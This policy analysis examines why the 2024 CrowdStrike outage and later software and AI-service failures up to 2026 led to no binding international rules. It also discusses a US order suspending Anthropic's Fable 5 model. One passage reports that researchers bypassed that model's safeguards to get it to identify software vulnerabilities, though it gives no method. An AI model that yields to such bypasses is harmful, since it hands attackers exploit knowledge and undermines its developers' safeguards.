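A state is responsible under international law only for conduct that counts as its own and breaches one of its obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out these conditions in 2001. A private company's conduct normally counts as the state's only if the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's "instructions" or under its "direction or control". American agencies bought Falcon, but there is no sign that any of them directed CrowdStrike to release the July file.

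In the same year the Commission completed separate articles on preventing harm across borders, which look more promising because they cover lawful activities, including those of private companies. A state should authorise such an activity in advance, assess its risks and notify other states that it might affect. However, the articles apply only to activities that could cause significant harm abroad "through their physical consequences", such as a chemical plant that could poison a river flowing into the next country. The file CrowdStrike released in July left computers physically intact, and most of the known losses were economic. Delayed surgery could arguably count as physical harm, but the Commission was concerned with a physical link between the activity and the damage. States have also not turned the articles into a treaty.

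Treaties on cybercrime deal with deliberate acts. The Council of Europe's convention of 2001 requires its members to criminalize interference with other people's data and systems "when committed intentionally". The UN adopted its own cybercrime convention in December 2024, five months after the outage. Neither treaty would require a government to regulate a vendor that was merely careless.

The UN's 11 norms are broader but voluntary. Under one, states should not "knowingly allow" others to use their territory to commit internationally wrongful acts with information technology, which does not cover an accident by a company. Under others, states should protect critical infrastructure and take "reasonable steps" to ensure the integrity of the supply chain. CADE's *Analysis of cyber failure of CrowdStrike and Microsoft* considers both relevant to the outage. On this reading, a government that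 does not examine an important supplier's release process is not doing what it promised, even if nobody attacked the supplier.

A more ambitious argument relies on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not harm other states. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the court said that due diligence includes adopting suitable rules and supervising private operators. By analogy, the United States should have supervised a company that could crash important computers in dozens of countries with one file.

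This analogy has several problems. In 2010 the court was applying a treaty about a shared river, and there is no comparable treaty on software. The American government did not know about the fault in July 2024, whereas Albania must have known about the mines. It is also unclear which legal right of another state the outage violated, since most of the direct victims were businesses and individuals. Governments also disagree about whether a general duty of due diligence applies online. The Netherlands has accepted such a duty, while the United States has said it does not see enough state practice to support one.

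The argument would be somewhat stronger after another such outage. Another state could cite the October 2024 guide as evidence that American agencies understood the danger of a badly managed update and knew of precautions against it. That state would still have to show that the United States had a legal duty to act on that knowledge.

### An accident that ended quickly

No state had an obvious claim under existing law, but states can make new law. No government has publicly explained why it did not try to, so the reasons have to be inferred from what governments and international bodies did instead.

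The most obvious explanation is that there was no attacker. Diplomats can condemn an attacker and perhaps punish one, but the company responsible for the outage had already apologised. In November 2024 the UN Security Council met to discuss ransomware at the request of the United States. According to the United Nations, the American delegate said that ransomware incidents had led to more than $1.1 billion in payments in 2023. The estimated loss to the Fortune 500 from the CrowdStrike outage was almost five times as much, although ransom payments are only part of what ransomware costs. A speaker at the meeting said that one attack had cost an organisation about $900 million in operating revenue.

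Persi Paoli and colleagues report partial evidence against this explanation. Over time, states in the UN working group talked less about who was behind an incident and more about its effects, such as failures that spread from one sector or country to another. Several argued that the group should choose which incidents to discuss by their scale and severity, and a large accident would meet that criterion. However, they used the criterion mainly to discuss malicious activity without having to agree on who was to blame. States also raised an accidental flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, but attackers had exploited that flaw.

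The financial bodies were more ready to deal with accidents. The G7 Cyber Expert Group uses a definition of "cyber incident" that includes incidents without malicious intent, and FIRE, the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) reporting format, covers all kinds of operational failure. These bodies still produced no binding rules, but this is weak evidence about whether the lack of an attacker mattered, because neither the FSB nor the Basel Committee can create legal obligations for states.

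A second possibility is that recovery was too quick for pressure to build. Knot wrote in his letter to the G20 that the "quick resolution" of the outage, and of separate failures in payment and messaging systems that July, meant they had not compromised financial stability. Many firms had still struggled to carry out their core business. The letter was about finance, though, and some other organisations, such as Delta, recovered more slowly.

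The lack of proven deaths may also help explain why no international rules followed. Legislatures had no grieving families to hear from, and there was no inquest. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because none of the international texts mentions deaths or their absence as a reason for doing more or less.

### A vendor that fixed the fault and private parties that paid

CrowdStrike had strong reasons to repair its release process. Its share price had fallen sharply, its customers could switch to a competitor, and a second crash could have ruined it. Within two weeks it was doing most of what a rule on staged rollouts would have required. The UN working group held its next formal session more than four months after the outage, and by then a proposal to make CrowdStrike release updates in stages would have looked out of date. This is good evidence that there was little urgency about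 CrowdStrike, but it does not explain why governments made no binding rule for other vendors.

Other governments may also have been reluctant to blame the United States for letting an American company cause the outage, because the country was itself among the worst affected. Malaysia's government sought compensation from CrowdStrike and Microsoft rather than from the American government. Russia and China, which might have been more willing to blame the United States, reported no impact. These facts are consistent with the explanation, but no government has said that it held back out of sympathy.

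Private parties handled most of the disputes over money among themselves, through contracts, insurance and the courts. Governments did not have to spend billions rescuing an airline or a bank, so finance ministries had little reason to seek repayment from another state. Passengers and small businesses bore many of the losses, and they were too scattered to put much pressure on their governments.

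Some governments already had laws they could use or were about to bring into force. The FCA gave examples of how compliance with Britain's existing rules had helped financial firms respond to the outage. The G7 experts cite the EU and British systems for supervising critical suppliers as ways to identify the most important companies. A British or European official could reasonably have thought that the problem was being dealt with, at least for banks. This explanation works less well for the United States, which had no comparable law for security vendors but also did not seek an international rule.

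### A UN process already divided over binding rules

States had been arguing about binding rules for cyberspace long before the outage. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), Russia, Iran and their allies used the UN working group to push for a new legally binding treaty. Other governments preferred to carry out the existing voluntary norms. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2024) reports that in December 2024 Japan and Britain argued against developing even new norms at that time. A Western government that proposed a treaty on software updates would therefore have risked strengthening the case for a much wider treaty it opposed.

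The group also worked by consensus, so a few objections could stop a proposal. Kenya suggested a voluntary UN collection of information about cyber threats, which would not have assigned blame for attacks. Many states were interested, but others worried that it would become political, and none of the group's agreed reports included it. If states could not agree on sharing threat information, a binding duty to supervise software companies had little chance.

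Each explanation leads to a different expectation about another failure:

| Explanation | What it predicts in another case |
|---|---|
| No attacker | Governments react more strongly to an attack than to an equally harmful accident |
| Fast recovery | Demands for rules grow if important services stay down for weeks |
| No proven deaths | Confirmed deaths lead to public inquiries and stronger demands for rules |
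| The vendor fixed the fault | Governments intervene if the vendor cannot fix the fault or would lose money by doing so |
| The home state was badly hit | Other states complain to the home state if it escapes the harm |
| Private parties absorbed the losses | Governments seek compensation if public budgets have to cover the losses |
| National law was in place | Governments use existing laws first and look for new ones if those fail |
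| States were divided over binding rules | Even a much worse failure produces only non-binding guidance, unless a smaller group of states acts alone |

Most of these explanations imply that a worse accident could have led to a binding rule, but the division at the UN implies that it probably would not have. The outage alone cannot show which is right, because it was mild in several respects and happened while states were deadlocked. There is good evidence for the deadlock and for states paying more attention to attacks than to accidents, but much weaker evidence on deaths and on sympathy for the United States.

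### Was a binding rule needed?

People in one country can depend on a company that only another country can easily regulate. The FCA had no general power over CrowdStrike's releases, and a smaller country would have had even less influence. A treaty could have required each member state to make the vendors of widely used kernel software test their updates, release them in stages and report serious failures to the other members. It could also have required an independent investigation, which the United States never carried out.

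CrowdStrike's reforms do not remove another risk, which no single customer can manage. BIS's *Sound management of third-party risk*, a summary of the Basel principles, warns that a financial sector's dependence on a few suppliers can create systemic risk, a danger to the sector as a whole. A bank can check its own suppliers, but it cannot easily see how many other banks would fail at the same time.

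A treaty would have been slow. The UN working group's chair, Burhan Gafoor, told delegates that states had taken more than ten years to turn one sentence about a directory of contacts into a working directory. CrowdStrike changed its release process in 13 days. A detailed rule could also have become outdated or delayed urgent protection against an attack, and states would have needed a way to check that vendors complied.

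Organisations can also do a lot to protect themselves without a treaty. The World Economic Forum (2024) presented preparation as the major lesson of the outage, but the poorest hospitals are the least able to afford preparation.

The strongest objection to a treaty is that the United States could have achieved most of its purpose alone. CrowdStrike and Microsoft are both American companies, so an American law requiring staged rollouts would have protected their customers everywhere. Passing one would have been quicker than persuading almost 200 governments to agree. But relying on American law leaves other countries' safety dependent on a legislature they do not elect, and Congress did not pass such a law.

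An agreement limited to reporting would have been easier to justify than detailed international rules on how to release software. It would not have slowed security updates, and it would have given governments outside the United States a right to information about a failure that affected their own hospitals and airports. FIRE already provides much of the format for such reports in finance, but each authority can decide whether to use it.

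## Similar software failures from 2000 to 2026 and what followed them

Other failures can help test the explanations for the lack of a binding international rule, because they differ from the CrowdStrike outage in cause, scale or timing.

| Failure | Cause | Reach | Duration | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec, May 2007 | Update removed Windows system files | Thousands to millions of PCs, mainly in China | Corrected the same day, then repairs by hand | No new rules |
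| McAfee, April 2010 | Update removed a Windows system file | Hospitals, shops and universities in several countries | Withdrawn within hours, then repairs by hand | No new rules |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Detection rule used a missing value | 8.5 million PCs worldwide | About ten days | Hearing, reviews, non-binding guidance |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Blank fields in a policy crashed Google's code | Online services worldwide | Up to about seven hours | No new rules |
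| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Automated programs deleted an address record | Thousands of companies | About 15 hours | British MPs asked why Amazon was not a critical third party |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized data file crashed its software | Websites worldwide | About six hours | No new rules |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Dormant Windows defect under heavy load | 74 countries | Almost 24 hours | Criticism and a request for a briefing |
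| US air traffic network, November 2026 | New router flooded the network with messages | United States | More than four hours | Testimony to Congress |

### Antivirus updates in 2007 and 2010

In May 2007 Symantec's antivirus program misidentified two files in the Simplified Chinese edition of Windows XP as malicious software and removed them, which left the computers unable to start. Symantec later offered affected customers free software and moved to gradual releases.

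McAfee made almost the same mistake three years later with a file that Windows XP needs for its background services, and a routine security update disabled customers' computers. Hospitals in Rhode Island turned away some patients, and the Australian supermarket chain Coles lost the use of many tills. George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology officer at the time, co-founded CrowdStrike the following year and became its chief executive.

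### Cloud failures in 2025

Two of the 2025 failures closely resemble CrowdStrike's. Google's failure in June was caused by a policy update with blank fields, which Google's systems copied around the world within seconds. In November Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, changed the permissions on a database. The change doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's software uses to recognise automated visitors. The software had a fixed limit on the number of entries and crashed when the file exceeded it. Cloudflare sends this file to its whole network every few minutes to keep up with attackers. CrowdStrike gave the same reason for sending content updates to all its customers at once.

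Amazon's failure, by contrast, came from two automated programs updating the address record of a database service. The slower one replaced the new record with an old one. A clean-up step then deleted the old record, so other computers could no longer find the service.

By June 2025 CrowdStrike had been releasing content in stages for ten months, and American and Australian agencies had published their guide to safe deployment. Google and Cloudflare still sent similar changes everywhere at once, so CrowdStrike's quick repair did not protect their customers. On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare again sent a configuration change everywhere at once, disrupting about 28% of its traffic for 25 minutes.

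### Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026

Microsoft 365, the company's package of email and office services, went down on 12 November 2026, according to Microsoft's final report (2026). 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a consultancy's summary of that report, puts the start at 16:20 UTC and the end at 16:10 the next day. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives the date as 11 November, which must be wrong because at 16:20 UTC on the 12th it was no longer 11 November in any time zone. The earlier date may come from a bug that, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, appeared the day before the outage.

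The servers that pass traffic to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, had a Windows defect that did no harm until certain conditions arose. On 12 November, planned maintenance had left fewer servers in use, traffic from the Teams meeting service had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says the system could normally have coped with all of this at once. Because of the defect, servers stopped responding under the load, and the failure spread. Lacsina reports in *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage* that more than 80% of the affected servers became unresponsive.

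The defect dated from July, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. Like the missing 21st value in Falcon, it had been on working machines for months. Microsoft's tests also failed to match real conditions, because the newer servers were more vulnerable than those in its laboratories, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

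Microsoft ran the servers itself, so customers did not have to repair anything, but the recovery was still not quick. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a status message in which Microsoft admitted that its actions so far had not brought the expected relief. Microsoft then restarted part of the system and checked that it stayed stable before restarting more of it.

Constantin reported that the Microsoft outage had effects in 74 countries. Deutscher wrote that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes, which is probably too high, because the severity varied by region and some users kept partial access. *How the Microsoft outage impacted courts and governments* (Lotz, 2026) reports that courts and governments in many countries had trouble working. Tsai quotes press reports that hospitals and police departments had to work around the failure and that it disrupted the Japanese government's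 systems. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, ranked it with the CrowdStrike outage and suggested it might be worse. The Microsoft outage probably affected more people, but their computers still worked, and most had their email back after a day.

### The ground stop of 13 November

The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since September 2001. More than 12,000 cancellations followed, according to Deutscher.

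The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, explained the cause to a House subcommittee on 1 December. A technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, had installed a new router on a fibre optic line without knowing the line was defective. Focal News' *FAA Chief* (2026) reported that the router was hard to configure and that the technician "ultimately forced it through". This set off a flood of messages through a backup copper line, and 17 of the FAA's 22 regional centres reported intermittent radar and radio signals.

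The FAA and the two companies involved gave different explanations. Bedford blamed a "bad installation", as ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reported. L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router, said it had worked as the installer configured it. All three accounts could be true, but each party placed the main fault outside its own work. Technicians had installed the same device on the network at least 68 times without trouble. As with CrowdStrike's earlier detection rules, those successes could not reveal a weakness that caused harm only under unusual conditions.

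### JPMorgan, Apple and the National Security Agency

On 16 November customers of several large American banks had trouble reaching their accounts or sending money. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in a hardware system on its premises. Its spokesman denied that the problem was systemic and said other banks had delays only in transactions with Chase (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). But Chase is party to so many transactions that a fault confined to it can still disrupt other banks' customers. A separate failure at United Airlines the same day took some of its pilots' applications offline for 30 minutes.

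On 17 November Apple's App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare services stopped working after what the company called an internal update. AsiaOne's *Apple joins a parade of technology hiccups in recent days* (2026) also mentions problems signing in to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence, lost the use of a classified internal network. The NSA attributed this to "scheduled routine maintenance" and said its critical work continued.

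### Whether hurried patching played a part

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, said there was "zero evidence" of hackers or a hostile state behind any of these failures. He also said that the events were distinct and had different causes (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*).

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked many of these failures to organisations patching flaws on a much larger scale than before, according to Deutscher. AI models had found thousands of vulnerabilities in the preceding months, and administrators had to fix them before attackers could use them. Prince Kohli, who runs a software testing company, said firms were deploying fixes without fully understanding the effects on connected systems. His company would benefit if firms tested more, but his explanation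 is plausible.

The evidence is strongest for the NSA. In October AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Clayton told Fox News that some systems, including some at the NSA, did "not come back up" after the patching that followed. The agency's explanation that it was doing maintenance is consistent with his account, since maintenance includes installing patches.

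For the other failures, the evidence either links them only weakly to vulnerability patches or suggests another cause. The FAA was replacing copper lines with fibre. JPMorgan mentioned a bug but no patch, and Apple did not say what its update was for. Microsoft's defect came with a network fix that the company began deploying in the summer, before the PHP alert.

Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that Microsoft denied "AI / agents" had caused its outage. Microsoft did not explain the purpose of the summer fix, so the fix could still have addressed a flaw that AI had found.

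Slower patching also carries risks. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, and reached many organisations that had not yet installed the fix.

### The official response so far

The FAA's Bedford testified to Congress 18 days after the ground stop, whereas CrowdStrike's hearing took place 67 days after its outage. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told Congress on 2 December that his department needed to watch its contractors more closely, according to the Associated Press's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026).

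Microsoft faced less formal pressure. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, apologised at a company conference on 17 November (Kelly, 2026, *Satya Nadella issues apology to customers in wake of Microsoft 365 outage*). Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, asked the administration to brief Congress on the Microsoft, FAA and NSA failures (Skinner and Miller, 2026, *NSA Down*). In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, said the outage showed the danger of depending on a few American suppliers. She added that the government could not tell her committee how much it spent on technology or which companies it paid (UK Parliament, 2026, *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages*).

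The proposed American review board for cyber incidents and AI could eventually investigate such failures. But three weeks is too short to judge the response, and no government appears to have proposed an international rule. As in 2024, officials have concentrated on organisations they already oversee.

### When there was an attacker

WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Six weeks later, attackers hid another destructive program, NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion, which is also the top of Fitch's range for the CrowdStrike outage. NotPetya is a useful comparison because, like the CrowdStrike outage, it began with a trusted update.

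The political responses were very different. The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. In 2018 it imposed sanctions over both attacks and charged a North Korean programmer, and in 2020 it indicted six Russian military intelligence officers. The European Union created a legal basis for sanctions against cyberattackers in 2019 and used it over both attacks in 2020.

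This is good evidence that governments respond more strongly when there is someone to punish, but much weaker evidence that an attack would have led to rules for software vendors. The EU's sanctions law binds member states, but it targets attackers and does not require anyone to test or stage an update. WannaCry and NotPetya did not lead to a treaty on software safety either.

### When there was a deadline

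The year-2000 problem was known in advance. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. National coordinators from more than 120 countries met at the United Nations in December 1998, and an international centre for sharing information opened two months later with World Bank funding. The United States and Russia jointly staffed a centre in Colorado to prevent a computer error from making either country believe the other had launched missiles.

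Governments can therefore coordinate when there is no attacker, even if they distrust each other. In this case they were all exposed, none had to accept blame, and they knew the date in advance, which they would not with an ordinary faulty update. Even with these advantages, they relied on voluntary cooperation rather than a treaty.

It is hard to say how much the coordination of Y2K repairs achieved. Few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000, which could mean that the repairs worked. But some countries that had spent much less also had few problems, so critics argued that the danger had been exaggerated.

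### Whether markets reward fragile systems

Raghavan and Schneier (2024), in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, argue that companies have a financial reason to build systems that break easily. Spare capacity and careful releases cost money every year, while a disaster may never come. A supplier also earns more if customers depend on it heavily and give it deep access to their systems, and other people bear much of the loss when the supplier fails. They want companies to accept some inefficiency and to break their own systems deliberately to find weaknesses before they cause an accident.

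The CrowdStrike outage fits this argument, since most of the losses stayed with customers, insurers and the public.

Customers who share a supplier may have chosen the more reliable product, but they can also all lose service at once. A service that fails for one full day in a year still works 99.7% of the time, and a small firm that ran its own email server might do worse. But suppose 365 hospitals each lose their email for one day a year. If the days are spread evenly, one hospital is affected each day and the others can help it. If all the hospitals use the same supplier, they may all lose email on the same day. The total number of lost days is the same, but the harm is probably greater, and no hospital can prevent it by choosing its own supplier carefully.

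Public bodies have the same weakness. The FAA does not seek a profit, yet one installation in Arkansas disrupted both its primary and backup lines. Tight budgets can discourage spare capacity as much as shareholders do. Markets therefore explain part of the problem, but public ownership alone would not solve it.

### What the count can show

The table contains eight accidental failures, and the JPMorgan, Apple and NSA cases bring the total to 11. None led to a binding international rule. The chance of one may still be above zero, because such a small sample can easily miss an outcome that happens occasionally.

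The rule of succession is a simple way to allow for this. If an outcome has occurred *s* times in *n* cases, its estimated probability in the next case is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). The formula assumes that, before seeing any cases, we considered every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. For the six failures up to 2025, it gives (0 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 12.5%.

| Cases counted | Number | Estimated chance of a binding rule next time |
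|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike only | 1 | 33% |
| Failures from 2007 to 2025 | 6 | 12.5% |
| The same, with the five from November 2026 | 11 | 7.7% |
| An imagined list with many smaller outages | 100 | 1.0% |

The estimate depends heavily on which failures we count. Adding minor outages that nobody would expect to lead to a treaty would push it close to zero. The estimate is also very uncertain, since with six cases the same assumptions leave a 5% chance that the true probability is above 35%.

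Even that range is too narrow, because the formula treats the cases as independent. Five of the 11 happened within a week, under the same governments and after the same years of disagreement at the United Nations. If states were deadlocked throughout, we learn little more from several failures without a treaty than from one. If the six earlier cases were only as informative as two independent ones, the estimate would rise to 25%. The five recent cases add almost no information yet, because governments have had no time to negotiate.

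The cases are also alike in severity. Services came back within hours or days, and none of the failures is known to have killed a large number of people. Accidents in other fields have led to binding rules when the harm was much greater. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, states adopted two treaties within five months, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. A software failure that killed hundreds of people might resemble Chernobyl more than it resembles these outages, and counting past outages cannot show which comparison is better.

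## When a widely used AI model becomes unavailable

Hosted AI models fail often. They depend on the same kinds of servers, networks and configuration files that failed at Google, Amazon and Microsoft in 2025 and 2026. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026. It contains 709 disruptions that lasted between one hour and a day and could have delayed software developers. They occurred at 17 companies that make AI models, an average of about two a month per company. These failures were much shorter than the CrowdStrike outage, partly because hosted models do not run on customers' own computers.

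### How a hosted model reaches its users

When someone types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, the question goes over the internet to OpenAI's service. Ordinary programs there check the user's account, fetch the earlier conversation and send it with the question to a copy of the model running on specialised chips. Other companies' software can also send requests directly to the service, so a bank's employees may use a model without knowing whose it is. Cloud companies, rather than the model's developer, own many of the chips and data centres.

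A fault at any of these points or a government order can make the model unavailable. The first four examples below come from OpenAI, which publishes reports on many of its failures.

| Where it stopped | Date | Cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | 25 July 2026 | Configuration update did not match a program already in use | 51 minutes, then another 34 |
| Chips that run the model | 4 March 2026 | Scheduling system carried out many queued changes at once | About 30 minutes |
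| Cloud | 26 December 2024 | Power failure in a data centre | Up to 7 hours 40 minutes |
| Network | 23 July 2026 | Maintenance removed routes for traffic | 6 hours 42 minutes |
| Legal order | 12 June 2026 | US export controls on two Claude models | 19 days |

The failure of 25 July 2026 had a similar cause to CrowdStrike's. According to OpenAI (2026), a new configuration was incompatible with the version of an internal program already in use, so the program could not retrieve users' data. Engineers restored the service by rolling the configuration back. Then a bug in the deployment system let an automated process send out the same configuration again, and they had to roll it back again. OpenAI said it would extend its testing and monitoring to catch such problems before a change reached all users. CrowdStrike had taken similar steps two years earlier.

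OpenAI's rollback was enough to fix the problem, unlike CrowdStrike's, because customers' own computers had kept running. A hospital that relied on OpenAI's model could still have opened its patient records, even if staff had to write their notes without AI help.

An AI company cannot always repair an outage alone. During the power failure of December 2024, OpenAI had copies of its databases in other regions, but switching to them required manual work by the cloud company (OpenAI, 2024). In the network failure of 23 July 2026, an infrastructure provider's maintenance system changed more network devices than intended (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's engineers moved traffic away from the affected region. The infrastructure provider restored the connections, but its automatic defences against attacks then began to drop traffic, causing a second wave of errors.

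Two studies of Microsoft's AI services also suggest that engineers can fix many failures centrally. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) found that only about 28% of incidents needed an urgent code fix. Engineers resolved many of the others by rerouting traffic or adding capacity. The same study attributes about 60% of incidents to the software that runs the model, while *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) identifies infrastructure as the primary cause. The two studies may distinguish software from infrastructure differently.

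### Three outages on 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Claude (Anthropic), ChatGPT (OpenAI) and Grok (Elon Musk's SpaceXAI) failed within an hour and a half of one another. The times below come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and a copy of OpenAI's log in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

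| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:05 | Outage at its data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | About 14:43 | 16:55 | A "routing error" |

All three had problems at the same time for about an hour and a half, although not every request failed. By 15:25 most Claude models had recovered and only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had unusual numbers of errors, according to the copy of Anthropic's log in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

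Some reports added Google's Gemini as a fourth failure. Users complained about it, but Google never reported an outage (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*). CircleID also found no matching incident in Google's public record of cloud failures.

Nobody has shown that the three confirmed outages had a common cause. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud failure at the time, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally.

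A link between the Claude and Grok outages is plausible, since they began within about seven minutes of each other. Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that in May Anthropic agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 chips. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" after the outage without naming them. Anthropic had not said whether it was one of those affected. If Anthropic was using all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably ran on other machines, so a common fault would have had to be in something they shared, such as a power supply or a network connection.

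ChatGPT failed more than an hour later, and there is less reason to connect its failure to the earlier outages. Some people on X suggested that users of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits that explanation, but OpenAI blamed a routing error and did not mention extra demand.

### Evidence of harm beyond complaints

The September outages spread to products built on the models. Cursor, an AI coding program, had errors for 2 hours and 14 minutes because of Anthropic's failure, according to Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026). At Duke University, the outage affected the university's version of ChatGPT and another service, DukeGPT (Duke University's *AI*, 2026).

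There is little evidence of more serious harm. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes lost access but no physical harm. Its AI-written summary wrongly states that the companies confirmed all four outages. The Slovenian magazine Monitor observed in *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) that the world carried on, although Slovenians had to proofread their own texts and write their own code for a few hours.

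Wu measures the effect more carefully, by studying people who write programs that trade automatically on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Ethereum records both the release of new trading programs and the trades of existing ones, so Wu could compare each with the register of AI outages. On the day of an eight-hour disruption to AI coding services, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell by about a third. It was down by about as much two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use traded as usual.

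Wu's explanation is that programmers rely on AI to write and test their code, but the finished programs run without it. A trading program must react within milliseconds and a hosted model takes seconds to answer, so the model cannot be part of each trade. The blockchain does not record who was using which AI service, but contracts unrelated to trading showed no similar drop, which makes a general slowdown less likely.

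The harm in this case was mostly delay. Wu also cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant failed, the staff kept working at their faster pace, which suggests that they had learned from it. Neither group's work is much like that of a hospital ward, and an outage would do more damage where work cannot continue without the model's output.

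### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A US government order, not a technical fault, caused the longest interruption in the table. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, it received the order, which required it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

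The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company did this because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the findings were minor and that other public models could produce them. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

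The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the order probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

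A hosted model is especially easy to withdraw in this way because it does not run on customers' computers. Anthropic could therefore switch off Fable 5 everywhere in one evening, just as OpenAI could repair ChatGPT without visiting its customers. If the United States had ordered CrowdStrike to cut off foreign customers, those customers would have lost updates and online analysis, but the sensors already on their computers could probably have kept working for a while with their existing rules. Rolling back an update could not have helped Anthropic's customers, because only the government could lift the order.

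The withdrawal was still a weak test of how much people depended on AI. Anthropic called Fable 5 a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but it had been public for only three days. Few organisations could have rebuilt important services around it in that time. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, remained available, so most customers could probably return to what they had used the week before. An order that removed every Claude model after a year of use would have been a much stronger test.

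### How governments and firms reacted

Other governments objected quickly, though the practical damage was probably small. Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). At a G7 summit that week, Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that his country would not buy models if the seller's government could "just flip the switch". Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to develop its own AI.

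More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter arguing that the order deprived defenders of their best tools while Chinese AI advanced. Others thought Anthropic was to blame for the order. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, said a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

The controls ended, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the department could impose them again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, which included reporting malicious activity to the government (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at the government's request.

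Macron's warning shows political concern, but it is not evidence that France or anyone else changed supplier. A country that wants protection from such an order has two main options. It could pay for a domestic hosted model, which would need chips and data centres that few countries have. Or it could use an open model, which anyone can download and run on their own servers. No foreign government could switch off a copy already running there, but each organisation that ran its own copy would have to install corrections itself instead of relying on the provider to fix the model centrally.

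### How concentrated the supply is

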